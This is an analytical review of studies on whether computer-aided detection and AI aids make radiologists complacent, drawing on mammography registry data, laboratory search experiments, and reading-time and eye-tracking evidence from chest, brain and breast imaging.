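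Diagnostic Imaging reported that most radiologists disputed the conclusion that CAD might do more harm than good, though prominent ones agreed that misuse was a worry. Nobody knew how often radiologists departed from the intended procedure. The study behind the conclusion was observational, and only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer, so its estimate of sensitivity was very uncertain. A larger analysis, summarised by NEJM Clinician, covered 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres, 25 of which used CAD. At the centres that introduced CAD, specificity fell only from 91.9% to 91.4%, and sensitivity did not change.

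Once digital mammography was common, there were enough data to compare the same radiologists with and without CAD. Between 2003 and 2009, 271 radiologists interpreted 495,818 digital mammograms with CAD and 129,807 without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, specificity was almost identical, and the detection rate was 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD didn't change the results, so inexperience with the software can't explain why it failed to help.

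The result most relevant to complacency came from the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. After adjustment, the odds of detecting a cancer with CAD were 0.53 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Comparing the same radiologists removes stable differences in skill, but they may have used CAD at different sites or for more difficult cases. They also read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. At the overall cancer rate, these would include roughly 225 cancers, so the 6.3-point gap in sensitivity corresponds to about 14 cancers. The researchers urged caution about this subgroup.

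Overall sensitivity is also a poor way to detect harm from missing prompts. Suppose CAD marks 85 of 100 cancers, and a reader's recall of the 15 unmarked ones falls from 70% to 50%. The reader then misses three more unmarked cancers, but an improvement of about 3.5 percentage points on the marked ones would leave overall sensitivity unchanged. Neither American analysis separated marked cancers from unmarked ones. Even if they had, the registries recorded only the radiologist's assessment and any later diagnosis of cancer, so the analyses could not have distinguished missed cancers the radiologist never looked at from those they saw and judged harmless.

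## Unsearched areas in laboratory image search with detection cues

Laboratory researchers can record where people looked before they missed a target, which was not possible with the American registries. They also place the targets in the image and decide which ones the simulated software marks, so an unmarked target need not be harder to see than a marked one. In the British mammograms, by contrast, CAD mostly missed cancers that people also found difficult.

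### Lower coverage, with and without a cost

In *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked the eyes of 47 people with no medical training in two experiments. They searched for a letter T among Ls on a cloudy background of computer-generated noise. Some observers had a simulated CAD system that marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors, and the others had no marks.

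In the first experiment, the marks mainly showed where a target might be. They improved overall detection, but people missed unmarked targets more often than equivalent targets in searches without marks. In the second experiment, the marks were meant to help people judge what an item was. They had no measurable benefit and did not measurably harm detection of unmarked targets. In both experiments, people with marks looked at a smaller share of the search area.

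Coverage fell in both cases, but misses of unmarked targets rose in only one. A likely reason is that skipping background is fairly safe when items are easy to find but hard to identify. When items are hard to find, the skipped background may contain the target.

The drop in coverage also limits how many extra misses reduced search can explain. Suppose that observers cover 70% of an image without marks and 60% with them, and that targets appear at random places. The reduced coverage can then explain misses on about 10% of the targets. If misses rose by 25 percentage points on the same images, at least 15 of those points must have another cause.

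A more direct test is to check whether viewers fixated near each target they missed. Reduced search can fully explain a miss only if the viewer never looked near the target. The marks can explain only the increase in such misses over unaided search.

Asking people where they looked is a poor substitute for tracking their eyes. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, note that people lack a clear memory of where they have searched. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* describes evidence that people often fixate the same items repeatedly before they find a simple target. Someone who stops too early may believe they have looked everywhere.

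Eye tracking can also show whether expecting help weakens a first search, which we cannot learn by comparing decisions before and after the prompts. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports that Du-Crow and colleagues found people covered less of an image when they knew CAD would follow than when they searched without CAD. The marks had not yet appeared, so distraction by them cannot explain the difference.

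### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment that Kunar describes, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

Some of these misses are accidental responses, since a person who has pressed "absent" hundreds of times may press it again while looking at a target. *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) reviews experiments in which people could correct such errors. Allowing corrections reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The effect also persisted when experimenters told people to slow down or made them wait before answering.

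Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010 that people searching for rare targets stop sooner and require stronger evidence before they report one. A 2008 eye-tracking experiment by Rich and colleagues supports the first claim, as most misses of rare targets occurred because people gave up before fixating the target. The second claim fits findings that people become less willing to answer "present" when targets are rare, while their ability to tell targets from other items stays the same.

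Researchers attribute these two changes to reliance on CAD, but here they happen without any software. An experimenter who finds short searches and cautious answers on unmarked images therefore still has to show that the aid caused them.

The effect also occurs among radiologists. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

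Other clinical research has found little effect. In 2003, for example, Gur and colleagues varied how common chest abnormalities were and saw minimal change in the area under the ROC curve, which summarises performance over all possible thresholds for reporting disease. Radiologists could therefore have become much less willing to report abnormalities without changing that figure.

### Rare cancers and red boxes

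Kunar and colleagues tested whether cues offset the low-prevalence effect. They pasted a cancerous mass onto normal mammograms. In each experiment, they asked 24 people without medical training to press one key if they saw a cancer and another if they did not. Participants could correct a slip on the next image. In the first two experiments, participants looked for one particular cancer, which was present in either 50% or 2% of the images.

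The first experiment had no cues. In the second, a red box played the part of CAD. Of every 100 cancers, 60 were inside a box, 20 were outside a box that marked the wrong place, and 20 were on images with no box. About a quarter of healthy images also had a box. The last column of the table is calculated from the numbers of images in the 2% condition:

| Cue | Missed when cancers were common | Missed when cancers were rare | Chance of a cancer there when rare |
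|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% | 4.8% |
| No boxes in the experiment | 0.7% | 10.2% | 2.0% |
| Box in the wrong place | 2.5% | 14.8% | 1.6% |
| No box on this image | 1.7% | 25.8% | 0.5% |

The boxes did not offset the low-prevalence effect overall. After weighting by how often each kind of cue occurred, the miss rate for rare cancers was 11.5% with boxes, compared with 10.2% in the experiment without cues. Participants with boxes missed fewer of the marked cancers and more of the others. At these miss rates, the software would have to mark about 69% of the cancers correctly to match the overall miss rate without cues. The true figure could be higher, because people might rely more on a better system.

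Kunar and colleagues attribute the extra misses to over-reliance on CAD. Another possibility, suggested by the last column, is that the boxes sorted the images into groups with higher and lower cancer prevalence. Only one image in 188 without a box had a cancer, and people missed most cancers in that group. Some of the apparent over-reliance may therefore be the ordinary low-prevalence effect among unmarked images. But a box around a cancer also shows where to look, so prevalence can't explain the whole pattern.

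Response times suggest that people stopped searching early. When cancers were rare, participants took an average of 0.67 seconds to dismiss a healthy image without a box, compared with 0.93 seconds in the experiment without cues. Those who found an unmarked cancer took 1.09 seconds. But the participants with boxes judged 5,000 images in this condition, five times as many as the others, so practice may have made them faster. The responses to unmarked cancers may also have been slower because people take longer to press a key they seldom use.

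Kunar and colleagues recorded only responses, so they could not tell whether a participant had looked at a missed cancer.

### A range of masses

The other three experiments used four cancers and four benign masses. Without cues, participants missed 8.5% of the cancers when masses were common and 20.0% when they were rare. With boxes, the low-prevalence effect disappeared, and participants missed about 9% and 10% respectively. These two figures are again weighted by how often each cue occurred.

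Kunar and colleagues attribute this mainly to unexpectedly many misses when masses were common. That explanation fits the results for benign masses, but for cancers the larger change was in the rare condition, where misses halved. In that condition, participants also reported a mass on about 36% of healthy images, up from 13% without cues. Answering "present" more often reduces missed cancers even if the cues are useless.

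When cancers were rare, people missed 24% of those outside a box and 16% of those on images with no box, the opposite order from the second experiment. This counts against prevalence as a full explanation, because cancers were still rarer on the images without a box. The boxes may have drawn attention away from the rest of the image, or led people to think that any cancer would be inside.

Participants who reported a mass also had to say whether it was cancerous. When the image contained a cancer and they reported a mass, they correctly called it cancerous 74% of the time with no box, but only 60% of the time when the box was in the wrong place. Reduced search can't explain this drop if they had found the cancer. However, they never had to point to the mass, so some may have been reacting to harmless tissue inside the box. This is a serious possibility because they reported masses on nearly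 half of the healthy images with a box.

The fifth experiment, in which masses were always common, provides better evidence. Participants made false reports on only 11% of healthy images with a box, yet they still correctly identified fewer cancers with a misplaced box (72%) than without one (81%). At least some of them probably saw the cancer and judged it benign because it was outside the box.

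### "Cancer Present" and "Cancer Absent"

A bright box can attract the eye even if the person distrusts the software. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, wrong cues increased errors even after the experimenters told people not to use CAD. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced the box with a recommendation displayed beside the mammogram.

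Four groups of 36 to 39 people without medical training each judged 300 mammograms, 30 of them with a cancer. The system recommended recall for 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images. Only the messages differed between the groups:

| Group | Recall recommended | Recall not recommended |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Cancer Present" | no message |
| 2 | "Cancer Likely" | no message |
| 3 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
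| 4 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

Overall, people missed more cancers when the system did not recommend recall, and made more false alarms when it did. The gap in misses was larger with the wording "present" than with "likely", and when every image had a message. The wording had no detectable effect on false alarms. Group 1 missed the fewest cancers overall, so Patterson and Kunar recommend testing definite messages that appear only on suspicious images.

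Showing no message gave users the same information as showing "Cancer Absent", because about 5% of the images had a cancer in either case. An ideal user would have treated them alike. The gap in misses was larger when every image had a message, which suggests that an explicit all-clear influences people beyond the information it contains.

The second group is an unexplained exception, as its members missed more cancers when "Cancer Likely" appeared than when there was no message. Patterson and Kunar also had no group without CAD, and measured over-reliance as the difference between images with and without a recall recommendation. Correct messages can produce such a difference by helping, even if missing ones do no harm.

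Patterson and Kunar did not track eye movements either, but they used signal detection theory to measure sensitivity (the ability to tell images with cancer from those without) separately from the criterion (how much evidence a person needs before answering "present"). People applied a stricter criterion when the system did not recommend recall.

Stopping a search early can produce results that look like a change in judgement. Suppose a person who searches whole images reports 80% of cancers and makes false alarms on 10% of healthy images. If the same person searches only half of each image but applies the same standard of evidence, the figures fall to roughly 40% and 5%, and the calculated criterion rises from about 0.2 to 0.9.

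In this example, calculated sensitivity would also fall from about 2.1 to 1.4. Patterson and Kunar found no significant overall difference in sensitivity between images with and without a recall recommendation, which weakly favours a change in judgement over a change in search. But the difference depended on the messages, and people could have changed both.

### From students to radiologists

Many of the reasons for running these experiments are practical. If 5 in 1,000 women have cancer and CAD fails to mark one cancer in ten, researchers would have to screen about 40,000 women to get 20 unmarked cancers. In Kunar and colleagues' second experiment, every participant saw 20 unmarked cancers in the rare condition alone. The researchers also knew about every miss, whereas a screening service learns of one only if the woman develops symptoms or a later scan reveals the cancer.

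Patterson and Kunar add that laboratory experiments can rule out poor displays before anyone pays for a clinical trial, and that experts and novices search in similar ways. Kunar and colleagues also cite a 2004 experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which radiologists were more likely to miss masses outside the cued areas. However, only a few radiologists took part, and 45 of the 110 images had a mass.

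The effect may differ in size for radiologists, even if similar search principles apply. Radiologists have years of training and can compare several views and earlier mammograms, while the students saw one image at a time, often for about a second. The students also had little at stake, like the participants in the capsule simulation.

The cues also differed from real prompts. In Kunar and colleagues' second experiment, the box measured 9 by 8.5 degrees of visual angle on an image of about 10.7 by 18.6 degrees, so it enclosed more than a third of the image. About three quarters of the healthy images had no box, while roughly a fifth of healthy cases in the British trial had no prompts. Students could therefore use a missing box as a shortcut on most images, but radiologists using ImageChecker could do so far less often.

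The choice of targets also favours reduced search as an explanation, because Kunar and colleagues made sure that each cancer was clearly distinguishable once a person fixated it. This left little room for recognition and decision errors. Many real cancers are hard to recognise even when a radiologist looks straight at them, so even if unsearched areas explain most of the students' misses, they could explain a much smaller share of radiologists' misses.

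## Reading times with AI on brain angiograms and chest radiographs

Many reader studies record how long each reading takes, because a stopwatch is much cheaper than an eye tracker. If complacent readers search less, they should finish sooner, so a faster reading with AI could be a sign of complacency.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) timed nine radiologists as they searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. The scans were MR angiograms, a form of MRI that shows blood vessels. Three readers were residents with at most a year of neuroradiology, three were board-certified radiologists, and three were board-certified neuroradiologists. Each read every scan twice, once with commercial AI software and once without, at least four weeks apart. Both sessions included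 readings with and without AI, so practice should have affected the two conditions about equally.

Ten of the scans had at least one AI false positive, and the other ten had only correct AI findings. Before the first session, the researchers showed the readers five correct findings to build trust in the software. They also told the readers to look at the AI's marks before the original images. The designers of early CAD prescribed the opposite order for mammograms.

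The ratings in the table are for the vessels that the AI falsely marked, with 30 ratings per group in each condition. The times are averages over all 20 scans.

| Readers | Rated unremarkable without AI | Rated unremarkable with AI | Time without AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% | 228.2 s | 164.1 s |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% | 156.5 s | 126.2 s |
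| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% | 153.5 s | 117.9 s |

All three groups read significantly faster with AI, but only the inexperienced readers' ratings changed significantly. The very experienced readers saved 23% of their time with no overall change in their ratings. The inexperienced readers saved a similar 28% but responded very differently to false findings.

These averages don't show whether a reader who believed a false finding had spent less time on that scan. Kim and colleagues compared readers' mean times with their accuracy and confidence, but experience complicates the comparison. The more experienced readers tended to be faster, more confident and more accurate, so longer reading times didn't indicate better reading.

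Reduced search is an unlikely explanation for these errors, because a false mark leads the reader to the place where the evidence is. Half of the false findings were loops in a vessel, which can look like an aneurysm on a single slice. The researchers allowed readers to check by making a 3D reconstruction. A log of who did so would be the closest equivalent to the record of readings opened in the capsule, but the published results don't include one.

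A rating above "unremarkable" was also not necessarily an error, since the next step on the scale was "likely not present". The inexperienced readers' specificity fell from 0.81 to 0.66, but the drop was not statistically significant. However, they recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the 30 false findings, up from 9. The AI also raised their sensitivity from 0.69 to 1.00.

Kim and colleagues did not test AI false negatives, where a shorter search would probably do the most harm. Many of the readers assumed that the software had high sensitivity and worried little about aneurysms it might miss.

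Di Noto, Jankowski and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, found that AI lengthened readings of the same kind of scan. Two radiologists read 100 scans with and without AI. The junior reader's median time rose from 107 to 122 seconds and the senior reader's from 89 to 103. Neither reader's sensitivity changed significantly. Di Noto and colleagues attribute the longer times to the extra image that readers had to view and the software's 1.62 false marks per scan. Dismissing the false marks would account for the whole increase if each took about nine seconds. If each took longer, the readers must have saved time elsewhere, perhaps by searching less.

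### Where the saved time comes from

AI can shorten a reading by helping readers find a lesion sooner, by discouraging them from searching the rest of the image, or by making the report quicker to write. A second reading of the same image may also be faster through practice alone, so the cause of a shorter reading can't be determined from the total time.

Suppose that two radiologists each take 20 seconds to read a chest radiograph without AI, and 15 seconds with it:

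| | Either reader without AI | Reader A with AI | Reader B with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the nodule | 6 s | 1 s | 6 s |
| Examining the nodule | 4 s | 4 s | 4 s |
| Searching the rest of the lungs | 10 s | 10 s | 5 s |
| Total | 20 s | 15 s | 15 s |
| Fixation coverage of the lungs | 80% | 80% | 55% |

Reader A goes straight to the AI's box and then searches the rest of the lungs as usual. Reader B finds the nodule without help, takes the box as confirmation and stops early. Fixation coverage distinguishes the two because it drops only for Reader B. The time to first fixation on the nodule confirms that Reader A saved time by reaching it sooner. If a second, unboxed nodule were at a random place in the lungs, Reader A would look near it 80% of the time and Reader B only 55%.

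Real readers may do some of both. A reader who goes straight to a box skips the searching they would otherwise have done first, so they can cover less of the image without deciding to search less. Images with no boxes provide a useful comparison. If readers also speed up on those images, the time saved there must come from something other than boxes helping them find lesions.

Much of the time saved can come from faster reporting. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists’ Gaze*, Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) asked eight residents and medical students to report on 35 chest radiographs in three ways. The mean time per radiograph was 88 seconds when they typed free text, 37 seconds when they filled in a structured form, and 25 seconds when AI had already filled in the form. About four fifths of the saving came with the form, before the readers had any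 AI. Everyone used the three methods in the same order on the same images, so practice may also have contributed. Khoobi and colleagues doubt that it mattered much, because accuracy did not improve until the AI session.

An eye tracker separated time on the image from time on the report. The four less experienced readers looked at the image for 28.4 seconds when they wrote free text, 16.5 when they used the form and 8.8 when the form had the AI's entries, although the drop from 16.5 to 8.8 was not significant by itself. The more experienced readers' times did not change significantly. The less experienced readers still agreed better with an expert panel when they had AI, at 0.71 compared with 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The software scored 0.81 on its own, so readers could look less and still improve by accepting its entries. The published averages don't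 show how readers did when those entries were wrong.

The time AI saves also depends on how much a reader has to report. In the liver CT experiment in *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, AI reduced the median time from 38 to 30 seconds when radiologists had to report every lesion, but only from 18 to 17 seconds when they had to report just suspected metastases. Radiologists had to search the liver in both tasks, which suggests that AI mainly saved them time on recording and describing harmless lesions.

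A fall in average reading time doesn't show which readings became shorter. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, the median time fell from 6.0 to 3.0 seconds with AI, with no significant change in diagnostic accuracy. The mean fell more, from 28.0 to 9.5 seconds, so most of the reduction came from a minority of very long readings. These may have been difficult cases in which a long look was worthwhile, or the reader may have paused.

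Researchers can test whether short readings cause errors by imposing a time limit. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a pathology experiment that did this with a countdown. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, though it may have made people follow wrong AI output more closely when the bias occurred. The bias appeared in only about 7% of cases, which may have been too few to detect a change in frequency.

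### Chest radiographs with missing and wrong boxes

Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, recorded gaze as well as time. Three radiologists read 180 chest radiographs, 120 of which had a single nodule or mass. The researchers placed the boxes themselves to simulate detection software with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and told the readers these figures. Of the 120 lesions, 96 had a correct box, 12 had no box, and 12 were on images where the only box was in the wrong place. Twelve of the 60 images without a lesion had a false box.

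For the correctly boxed lesions, the boxes had these average effects:

| Measure | Change with boxes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation time | +4.9 s | 3.3 to 6.5 |
| Time to first fixation on the lesion | −1.3 s | −2.1 to −0.5 |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | +1.3 s | 0.6 to 1.9 |
| Length of the gaze path | +2,076 pixels | 1,337 to 2,816 |
| Lung coverage | +10.5 percentage points | 8.6 to 12.4 |

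The readers found these lesions sooner, but they searched more of the lungs and took longer overall. Complacent readers would be expected to search less and finish sooner. Matsumoto and colleagues call the observed pattern "find fast, verify thoroughly".

Every reader saw the images with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later. Practice or boredom could have made the second reading shorter and less thorough, which would make the boxes seem to have lengthened the search. The quicker first fixation with boxes is more convincing, because practice should have made readers find the lesions faster in the second session, without boxes.

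The readers differed greatly when the boxes were missing or wrong. The table shows how many cases out of 12 each reader got right. The middle row is calculated from the readers' overall sensitivity.

| Case | Radiologist 1: with boxes / without | Radiologist 2: with boxes / without | Radiologist 3: with boxes / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion with no box | 8 / 7 | 2 / 8 | 7 / 5 |
| Lesion with a box only in the wrong place | 9 / 7 | 0 / 8 | 6 / 6 |
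| Healthy image with a false box | 11 / 12 | 2 / 7 | 10 / 12 |

Radiologist 2 got 4 of these 36 cases right with boxes, compared with 23 without. The other two radiologists did about equally well in both sessions. Nearly all of the harm came from one reader, but an average over the three would have made it look like a moderate problem for everyone.

Radiologist 2 also looked least at correctly boxed images, taking a median of 5.2 seconds and covering 52.9% of the lungs, while the others took 13 to 15 seconds and covered at least 74%. This seems to support reduced sampling as the explanation, but a habit of looking at little of the image can't by itself explain why this reader did so much worse with boxes. In the session without boxes, Radiologist 2 covered even less of the same images (46.8%) and still had the highest overall sensitivity of the three.

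### Times split by whether the AI was right

Learning more would require the reading times and gaze measures for cases in which the boxes were wrong. Reader studies often divide their reading times in other ways. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* separates malignant from non-malignant cases, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* groups them by the label the AI assigned. Both methods average together the times for correct and incorrect AI output.

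An appendix to Matsumoto and colleagues' 2025 preprint gives separate figures, without statistical tests. Its session labels appear to be swapped, because the values for correctly boxed lesions match the main results only when the labels are reversed. The figures below therefore use the reversed labels.

On healthy images without a box, Radiologist 1 took a median of 17.6 seconds in the session with boxes and 10.4 seconds in the session without them. Radiologist 3's medians were 18.5 and 9.9 seconds. Time spent examining boxes cannot explain the difference, because these images had none. The readers may have searched harder because they knew that the software missed one lesion in five, or they may have been slower in their first session.

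Radiologist 2 did the reverse, spending 4.1 seconds on healthy images without a box in the session with boxes, compared with 16.8 seconds in the other session. The radiologist seems to have taken the absence of a box as a reason to stop, although coverage of the lungs fell much less than reading time, from 58.3% to 50.5%.

On images where a lesion had no box, however, Radiologist 2 took longer in the session with boxes than in the session without them, with a median of 11.7 seconds compared with 5.0. Coverage was also higher, at 61.6% compared with 41.4%, yet the radiologist found 2 of the 12 lesions instead of 8. In the capsule simulation, by contrast, the students who slowed down over the readings were the ones who rejected the wrong diagnosis.

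With boxes switched on, healthy images without a box and images with an unboxed lesion differed only in the radiograph. Radiologist 2 spent almost three times as long on those with unboxed lesions, so something in them probably held this reader's attention. The reader may have noticed a possible lesion and dismissed it because it had no box, which would be a decision error rather than a search error.

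That interpretation depends on only eight images with usable eye recordings in both sessions, and the appendix doesn't give the time the reader spent looking at the lesions. It also depends on the labels being swapped. If the printed labels are correct, Radiologist 2 read these images faster and covered less of them with boxes, and reduced search becomes a much better explanation for the missed lesions.

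## Eye movements in mammography with AI

Wrong AI output can greatly change how radiologists rate an image they are looking at. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image had a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

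Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives Dratsch and colleagues' results by experience. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers. The most experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions best, but their accuracy was still only 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right. The readers may have searched the images less, or seen the same features as usual and rated them to fit the suggestion. Dratsch and colleagues did not record gaze, although Medical Xpress (2023) reported that they planned to use eye tracking next.

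### Less coverage and better reading

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 12 Dutch screening radiologists as they read 150 mammography examinations, half of them with cancer. The radiologists read every examination without AI and then, at least 52 days later, with the commercial program Transpara. Transpara scores each suspicious region from 1 to 100 and sorts examinations into four risk categories by their highest score. Radiologists saw the category as soon as they opened an examination, but had to click a button to see the program's marks on the image.

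| Measure | Without AI | With AI | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation coverage of the breast | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Time spent looking at lesions | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Time to first fixation on a lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | 0.13 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | 0.93 | 0.97 | <0.001 |

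With AI, the radiologists looked at less of the breast, spent longer on the lesions and were more accurate, with no reliable change in reading time. An experimenter who measured complacency by coverage alone would have concluded that the radiologists were checking less carefully.

The researchers counted tissue within 2.5 degrees of a fixation as covered. Without AI, the radiologists recalled 82% of the cancers while covering only 11% of the breast, so they weren't looking at random places. A small drop in coverage is therefore weak evidence that they overlooked anything.

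*Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, a thesis by Gommers (2026), reports the results for individual radiologists. Breast coverage fell with AI for 10 of the 12. The largest drop was from 16.3% to 11.1%, and that radiologist's AUC rose by 0.05. The radiologist whose AUC rose most, by 0.07, covered slightly more of the breast with AI. Across all 12, the correlation between the change in coverage and the change in AUC works out at about −0.02. Twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but there is no sign that those who cut their coverage most did worse.

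The researchers also sorted the missed cancers by gaze, counting a miss as a decision error if the radiologist had looked at the lesion for more than a second. These counts are approximate, because they come from published percentages:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Search errors | 21 | 10 |
| Recognition errors | 50 | 24 |
| Decision errors | 94 | 81 |
| All missed cancers (of 900 readings) | 165 | 115 |

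Search errors, which lower coverage should make more common, fell by about half with AI. The radiologists had looked for more than a second at most of the cancers they still missed.

The share of each kind of error did not differ significantly between the sessions. The definition of a search error was also narrow, because a fixation within 3 degrees of the lesion's edge, in any view of the breast, counted as looking at the lesion. Some radiologists who met this criterion may have looked only near the lesion.

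### An accurate program and little to overlook

Looking less was fairly safe on these images because the program was so accurate. Its AUC was 0.99, higher than the radiologists achieved with or without it, and none of the 75 cancers fell into the low-risk category.

The average reading time combines two opposite changes. With AI, the radiologists spent less time on low-risk examinations (20.1 seconds instead of 25.1) and more on medium-high-risk ones (47.2 seconds instead of 36.7). In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers suggests that low scores probably reassured the radiologists and high scores prompted a second look. Every low-risk examination in the set was free of cancer, so reading these faster could not have led to a missed cancer. In ordinary screening, a few women in the low-risk category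 would have cancer.

The program rated four cancers as intermediate risk, and these were the closest this experiment came to AI false negatives. Radiologists recalled them in 22 of 48 readings without AI and 19 of 48 with it. The drop came entirely from one woman, whom eight radiologists recalled without AI and four recalled with it. Recalls of the other three cancers rose from 14 to 15. Gommers and colleagues do not report where the radiologists who changed their minds about her had looked.

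The AI did not help the radiologists reach lesions sooner, whereas the chest radiograph readers in the experiment by Matsumoto and colleagues found boxed lesions 1.3 seconds faster. This may be because the mammography readers had to press a button to see the AI's marks, while the chest readers saw the boxes from the start. The mammography readers' gaze covered 7.5% of the breast before they switched on the marks and 4.7% afterwards. Gommers and colleagues think that delaying the marks helped radiologists keep to their own search strategies. But people often look around an image first and then return to whatever caught their attention, so coverage might have narrowed late in the reading even without AI.

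### Cancers that the software missed

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) assembled a test set with many AI errors to find out what happens when the program is wrong. Ten readers from the English NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later, they read the same cases with Lunit software, which placed a prompt on any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The software missed 14 of the 40 cancers and placed false prompts on 14 of the 20 cases without cancer.

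| Cases | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI false negatives | Median sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| AI false negatives | Fixations per second | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| AI false positives | Median specificity | 21% | 39% |
| AI false positives | Length of a fixation | 0.56 s | 0.54 s |

Of the 14 cancers in the first group, the median reader found 10 without AI and five or six with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a p-value of 0.002 for this drop. If the test compared one sensitivity per reader, this is the lowest p-value an exact test on ten people can produce, and all ten would have found fewer of these cancers with AI. The harm would then be far more consistent across readers than in the chest radiograph experiment, where nearly all of it came from one radiologist.

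Taib and colleagues interpret the eye movements as reduced search effort that led to undetected lesions. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane goes further, writing that the eye-tracking data "explained the mechanism". This would be the full three-link chain, in which a reassuring aid leads to less looking and less looking leads to a missed cancer.

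Trade reports disagree about which cases had the shorter fixations. AuntMinnie attributes them to AI false negatives, and Pesapane's account is similar. The researchers' abstract reports them on AI false positives. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) also quotes the researchers describing "a quicker, more superficial review of FP prompts", although it misprints the fixation lengths as 54 and 56 seconds. The abstract and the quotation agree, so AuntMinnie's version is probably wrong.

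The mix-up matters because the readers judged the AI's false positives more accurately with AI than without it. If their fixations on those cases were shorter, they made better decisions while looking more briefly, just as lower coverage accompanied better decisions in the Dutch experiment. For the cancers the software missed, only the fixation rate remains to support the idea that readers searched less.

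### One fixation fewer in half a minute

Over a 30-second reading, the drop from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second amounts to about one fewer fixation (13.2 instead of 14.1), a decrease of 6%. Yet the median reader missed nearly half of the cancers they had found without AI.

A simple model gives a sense of how much a change of this size could explain. Suppose that each fixation has the same independent chance q of revealing the cancer. Then, after n fixations,

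chance of finding the cancer = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 14.1 fixations give a 71% chance, q is about 8.4%. With 13.2 fixations, the chance falls only to about 69%. It would fall to 39% only if the reader made fewer than six fixations.

The total number of fixations could have fallen more than the rate if the readings also became shorter. According to AuntMinnie, median reading times in the session with AI were 25 seconds for cases without prompts and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. Suppose readers took 34 seconds over a missed cancer without AI and 25 seconds with it, an assumption that favors the search explanation. They would have made 11 fixations instead of 16, and the same model predicts a fall from 71% to 57%, which is less than half of the actual loss.

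The model wrongly treats all fixations as equally useful, when one fixation on the cancer is worth more than ten elsewhere. With AI, a reader could make almost as many fixations as before but place them on false prompts and never look at the cancer. The fixation rate would barely change, even though reduced search of the unmarked areas would fully explain the miss. The small drop in the rate is therefore poor evidence for the search explanation, but it doesn't refute it.

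Knowing whether the readers had looked at the cancers they missed would largely settle the matter. In the Dutch experiment, 13% of the cancers missed without AI were search errors. If the same share held for the British readers, who missed 29% of these 14 cancers without AI, search errors would account for about 4% of the cancers. The two explanations then lead to very different predictions for the session with AI, when readers missed 61%:

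| If the additional misses were all | Search errors as a share of all misses with AI |
|---|---|
| cancers that readers never looked at | 59% |
| cancers that readers looked at and did not report | 6% |

Ten readers and 14 cancers would give about 85 misses with AI, enough to distinguish these predictions easily. Taib and colleagues' abstract reports average fixation rates for whole cases, but not how many of the missed cancers the readers had fixated.

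### What counted as a fixation

The British readers' fixation rates are also strangely low. In Gommers's thesis, Dutch radiologists reading without AI averaged 49 fixations in 25.7 seconds, or about 1.9 per second. This is four times the British rate, although both groups were experienced and were reading mammograms.

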